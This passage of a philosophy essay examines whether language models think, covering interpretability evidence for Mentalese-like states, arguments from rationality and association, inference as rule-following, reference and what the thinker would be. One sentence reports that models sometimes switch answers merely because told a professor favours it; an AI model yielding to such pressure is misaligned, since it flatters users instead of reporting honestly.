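The silent states that Gurnee and colleagues found have some of the properties Fodor expected of Mentalese. The model can use them without writing them down, and can use the same state in one inference about a capital and another about a continent. The states also aren't limited to the language of the conversation. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared among its internal states. Replacing them with "long" and "longer" made the model write the Chinese word for "long".

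The method can label a state only with a token from the model's vocabulary, and it misses concepts that have no single-token name. The English labels are therefore weak evidence against comparing these states to Mentalese, which is supposed to be distinct from English. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the states may be closely tied to words because words are the model's main input and its only output. They predict that a model that also produces images could develop a visual counterpart.

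A bigger difference is that Mentalese has sentences. The method produces a list of concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not the claim that spiders have eight legs. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the model combines these concepts in ways their method cannot show, and McCoy and colleagues' evidence that networks combine words with their roles makes this more likely. For now, the silent states look like part of the vocabulary of a Mentalese, but nobody has found its grammar.

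The silent states could also be a kind of non-linguistic interpretation, in which the model grasps what a sentence means without building a grammatical structure for it. One result gives this some support. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the silent states most heavily, the model failed almost completely at problems with an unspoken step, but could still judge whether sentences were acceptable. This suggests that the model handles some grammar separately from its silent reasoning. S.A., who could reason but not judge grammar, showed roughly the reverse pattern.

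But the model may still need grammar to reach those states. To identify the spider, it has to interpret "the animal that spins webs", and it may build a grammatical structure for that phrase before it represents the spider. To test this, researchers would have to disable the parts of the network that handle grammar, as Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did, and then check whether the model could still identify the spider and give the number of legs.

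## Whether linguistic structure is enough for thought

On the structural reading of the identity hypothesis, a language model would have thoughts if it built the same sentence structures as people do, in the same way. But Dupre's three marks of thought require more than structure. A model could build the structure for "The shop is shut" without drawing any conclusions from it. The structure might also not refer to any shop, or might not be anyone's thought.

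### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that thinkers are by nature rational and that ChatGPT, if it thought, would not be. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), who reply to them in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out the argument like this:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. Therefore, language models do not think.

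The conclusion follows, because nothing can be both rational and not rational. A thinker is rational, in the modest sense used here, if most of her inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs she starts from entail or support her conclusion. Someone who commits the occasional fallacy is still rational, so the first premise is compatible with psychologists' evidence that people make systematic mistakes.

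Stoljar and Zhang defend the first premise by imagining a creature whose beliefs never support any of its conclusions. They think we should conclude that it isn't a thinker at all, rather than that it is an extraordinarily bad one. This is reasonable, because if a man seemed to infer from the rain that his sister was a dentist, and from her being a dentist that seven was even, we would soon doubt whether we had understood what he believed.

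The second premise depends on what a model's beliefs would be about. Stoljar and Zhang hold that they would be about patterns of words, and that this would ruin the model's inferences about anything else. A person who sees smoke infers that something is burning. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) points out that a model that reads the word "smoke" often produces the word "fire" because the two words frequently occur together in its training text. But that pattern is no evidence of a fire. A model that inferred a fire from it would be systematically confusing words with the things they stand for.

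The model might instead conclude only that the word "fire" is likely to come next, which would be a correct inference. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang accept this possibility but think it gives little support to the claim that the model thinks, because the model would be reasoning only about words. But a model that reasoned correctly about words would be rational by Stoljar and Zhang's definition, so the second premise would be false and the model would be a thinker, though only about words.

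A system trained to predict words is also probably not limited to beliefs about words. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict what people write about it, in which case training would favour such representations. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against the "redescription fallacy" of assuming that a system trained to predict words does nothing else.

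A network called Othello-GPT learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers could still read the state of the board from the network's internal numbers. When they changed the numbers for one square, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. So a network that learns only from strings of symbols can represent something that the strings describe. But Othello has a small board and fixed rules. Later research also suggests that the network relies on many separate rules of thumb, some of which conflict, instead of one consistent picture of the board.

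What a state represents may also depend on its function. A frog has a neural state that is usually triggered by flies but sometimes by bees. On many theories, it represents flies because evolution selected it for detecting them, so it misrepresents a bee that triggers it. Training to predict words might select a model's states only for tracking words. But Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo argue that later training on human preferences can select states for getting facts right, since people prefer accurate answers. If so, some of a model's states could represent things in the world, such as fires.

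If Stoljar and Zhang are right, the structural reading of the identity hypothesis is false as it stands, because a model could build every structure that people build without thinking. A defender could reply that these structures must also be about the world to count as thoughts. This reply has good grounds, since Dupre's version already ties each thought to the particular people or things it is about.

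### Bad inferences and associations

Gottlieb and colleagues argue against the first premise. They say that anyone who is irrational makes incorrect inferences, which are still inferences. Since making inferences is a way of thinking, anyone who is irrational is thinking. Similarly, someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick. A teacher who finds a bad step in a student's proof concludes that the student still reasoned, though badly.

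They are right about individual mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang's creature gets everything wrong. The teacher can recognise a bad step because the rest of the page shows that the student is trying to prove something. If no line had anything to do with any other, she might well wonder whether he was doing mathematics at all. This hardly matters for today's models, though, because what they write usually follows from what they have read, if we take it to be about the world. They would be hopelessly irrational only if their beliefs were about words, so the argument depends mainly on its second premise.

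"Not rational" can also mean neither rational nor irrational, as a rock is. Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that a thinker could be like this too, because some human thinking is. For example, hearing the word "Paris" may make someone think of France without judging that Paris is in France, and the step from one idea to the other is neither correct nor incorrect. Gottlieb and colleagues call this associative thinking. They assume for the sake of argument that models have mental states about the world, and claim that if models think at all, they probably think only associatively.

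To tell association from inference, Gottlieb and colleagues ask what can change the step from one mental state to another. Suppose a woman eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and is violently sick. She later learns that somebody had poisoned it. If she had inferred that the fish was bad, she would now change her mind, but the smell will probably still make her feel sick. To weaken that association, she would have to smell lutefisk many times without being ill (extinction) or experience it together with something pleasant (counterconditioning). The researchers propose that a step is probably associative if these methods can change it directly and reasons cannot. Brain surgery doesn't count as a direct change, because it could disrupt an inference as easily as an association.

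They then consider four ways to change what a model does.

| Method | Example | Their classification |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on text | A model that always continues "sleep" with "furiously" reads many sentences in which other words follow, and stops doing it | Extinction |
| Training on human ratings | People give low ratings to the reply "that's a stupid question", and the model stops writing it | Counterconditioning |
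| Raising the temperature, a setting that gives less likely words a better chance | The model's answers become more varied | Not a direct change |
| Chatting | A user gives the model a reason, and it changes its answer | Neither a form of association nor a response to reasons |

### A model that withdraws a claim

Suppose a model writes that all prime numbers are odd, then withdraws the claim when a user points out that 2 is prime and even. This looks like a response to a reason, and Gottlieb and colleagues accept that chatting is the hardest case for them. They also accept that models can pick up a new pattern during a chat. For example, given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. This doesn't look much like learning by association.

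They answer that chatting leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They argue that one has to believe a reason to act for it, and that beliefs are lasting states, which a model would have to store in its parameters. They conclude that a model cannot acquire a belief from a chat, so what the user writes cannot be the model's reason for changing its answer.

This doesn't work for the prime number example. If a model stores beliefs in its parameters, it probably already believes that 2 is prime and even, and the user has only reminded it. It is also unclear whether a reason has to be a lasting belief. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form new long-term memories, but she can still follow a conversation and withdraw a claim when given a counterexample.

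Gottlieb and colleagues also consider the idea that chatting works by directing the model's attention. They reply that shifts of attention are rational or irrational only when an inference controls them, as when a prejudiced employer attends to the wrong parts of a CV because of what he has concluded about the applicant. To know whether an inference controls the model's attention, we would already have to know whether the model makes inferences.

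That may be so, but it leaves a gap in their argument. The argument requires that only extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a model's transitions. If chatting changes the transitions in some other way, this requirement is not met, even if the change isn't a response to reasons. They could reply that chatting changes nothing, because the model was already disposed to withdraw its claim on receiving that message. But a person who gives up a belief on hearing a counterexample was also already disposed to do so.

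Researchers could test this by telling one copy of the model that 2 is prime and even, another that 9 is odd and not prime, and a third only that it is wrong. The fact about 9 is true but doesn't contradict the claim that all primes are odd. If the model backs down equally often in each case, it is reacting to disagreement. This is a real possibility, since models sometimes switch to an answer merely because they are told a professor favours it. If the model backed down only when given the counterexample, and the same held for invented objects it had never read about, association would be a poor explanation.

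### Inference as a rule

A rival account defines inference by what causes a step, not by what can change it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who helped compile the list of six properties of mental languages, proposed it in 2018. On their account, a mind makes an inference when a rule built into it responds to the structure of its representations and nothing else brings about the step. One such rule is:

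*F*(*x*)
If *F*(*x*), then *G*(*x*)
Therefore, *G*(*x*)

The rule applies whatever *F* and *G* stand for. The thinker need not be aware of it, and she may often fail to follow it because she is tired or distracted. The rule could even be a bad one, such as inferring *F*(*x*) from *G*(*x*) and the same "if" sentence, so bad inferences also count as inferences on this account.

Because such rules ignore content, a model could follow one even if its words meant nothing. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) makes this point and treats whether models reason as a harder question than whether they have beliefs. But it holds that a model that reasons correctly does so by imitating valid arguments in its training text or its instructions.

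To show that a model does more than this, researchers would have to find a mechanism that matches a representation to the first half of an "if" sentence and produces the second half. The same mechanism should lead from "The shop is shut" to "Try the market" and from "The child is asleep" to "Turn the radio down". Disabling it should prevent both steps without affecting the information the model stores about shops or children.

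Some research comes close to this. Millière and Buckner describe a network that learned to follow chains of assignments in simple computer programs, such as *a* = *b* and *b* = 7. It first used shortcuts that depended on the content, but later developed a way to pass values along the chain whichever variables were involved. That network was trained only on this task. In models trained on ordinary text, researchers have found a mechanism for syllogisms that works regardless of their subject, though the model's knowledge of the world can override it when the two conflict. People also reason less accurately when a valid conclusion is hard to believe, so this is a weak reason to deny that the model follows a rule.

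Gottlieb and colleagues cite contrary evidence that networks of this type do not use variables. They also cite the philosopher Colin Klein, who argues that a model may represent structure without having structured representations. For example, the words "a three-storey house" represent a house with three storeys but do not have three storeys. If this is true of a model, it has no structured representations for a structural rule to work on.

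Structured representations are not enough for inference. A man might think "It's Sunday" whenever he thinks "The shop is shut" because the two lines occur together in a song. Both thoughts have the structure of a sentence, but that structure plays no part in getting him from one to the other. The structural reading must therefore also require that a model's linguistic structures lead to its conclusions because of how their parts fit together. Dupre already assumes this about human thought, so requiring it of machines isn't arbitrary. A model that used grammatical structures to read a sentence but reasoned with representations of another kind would fail this condition and be closer to Fodor's picture of the mind.

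### What a model's words refer to

A thought has to be about something, but a rule can operate on symbols that mean nothing. If the word "shop" in a model's structures refers to nothing, the sentence "The shop is shut" is neither true nor false, and it lacks the complete content that a thought requires. Sceptics argue that models' words do refer to nothing, because models learn only from strings of symbols, and the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what they stand for.

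Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that words can inherit their reference from a community of speakers. They imagine a student, Luke, who knows the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a sentence that wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence, it would refer to nobody. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The text that models learn from has the same kind of history, so their words could refer in the same way if models also belong to the community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether they do.

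In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) objects that a word's history is not enough to determine what it refers to. Kripke, on whose work the reply relies, thought that a person who learns a name must also intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Ostertag adds that every sample of water in the history of the word "water" also contained oxygen, so history alone cannot explain why the word refers to water and not to oxygen. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that models cannot have the intentions that meaning requires. Others think that a model's design can take the place of an intention, because developers build models to continue using words as people have used them.

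Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that a model's words inherit their reference, not that the model thinks. The name "Peano" in a library book refers to Peano, but the book isn't thinking about him. The reply does weaken Stoljar and Zhang's second premise, because if the word "fire" in a model's structures refers to fire, a belief made from those structures would be about fire too.

A Chomskyan defender of the identity hypothesis may be unable to use this reply. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy answer Mandelkern and Linzen from that tradition. They hold that people refer, not words. On their view, "lion" refers to nothing by itself, but someone can use it to refer once it is part of a phrase such as "that lion". This is close to Hinzen's view that grammar makes reference possible. Baggio and Murphy also think that many expressions can refer only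 if someone with intentions uses them from a position in physical and social space. When a model writes "here", it is hard to say which place that could be. If Baggio and Murphy are right, a model could have all of human grammar and still lack the point of view from which people use it to refer.

### Whose thought it would be

A person's visual system makes inferences that she does not make herself, and Gottlieb and colleagues draw the same distinction for models. A mechanism inside a model might follow a rule of inference without the model as a whole inferring anything.

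The whole could be the trained network, a single run of that network in one conversation, or the character the model plays in that conversation, and it isn't obvious which. Baggio and Murphy raise a similar problem when they ask whether the member of a linguistic community would be the model, its characters, both or neither.

The trained network is unlikely to be a thinker. It is a set of numbers that does nothing until a program runs it, and many copies may be running at once. After a correction, one run may output that 2 is an even prime while another still outputs that all primes are odd. If the network were the thinker, it would hold both views at once. Treating each run as a separate thinker avoids this contradiction, because only one of them has changed its mind.

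Gottlieb and colleagues' treatment of chatting depends on whether they mean the underlying model or a particular run of it. They say they often mean the model, and hope that nothing depends on the choice. The model's parameters stay the same during a conversation, but the text and the calculations based on it change with every message. A run could therefore acquire something like a belief that the model as a whole does not have.

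Another difficulty is that the views a model writes may not be its own. In a play, it may make one character believe in ghosts and another deny that they exist. A playwright can do the same, but she also has beliefs that guide her when she isn't writing dialogue. To find an equivalent in a model, researchers could look for states that stay the same whichever character is speaking and that also guide what the model does when it has a task of its own.

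A single run of a language model has some of what this requires, since the model can use one representation in several kinds of inference, as Gurnee and colleagues found. But on the philosopher Paul Boghossian's account of inference, a thinker must also take her premises to support her conclusion, which is why we can hold her responsible for reasoning badly. Nobody has shown that a run does this.

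A person's beliefs also combine with her desires to guide what she does. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose actions that help it reach a goal over several steps. Many systems that combine a language model with tools and memory arguably qualify as agents. But Butlin thinks desires require more, including a coherent set of goals acquired through learning. Most of these systems pursue goals their designers gave them.

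Defenders of the identity hypothesis can assume there is a thinker when they apply it to human beings, because every human language faculty belongs to a person. A defender who applies it to machines has to say what would count as a thinker. If she requires only that a linguistic structure be available for reasoning and action throughout a run, some existing systems may qualify. If she requires a lasting subject with aims of its own, a model could build the right structures, reason with them and even use them to refer to things, and still have no thoughts.
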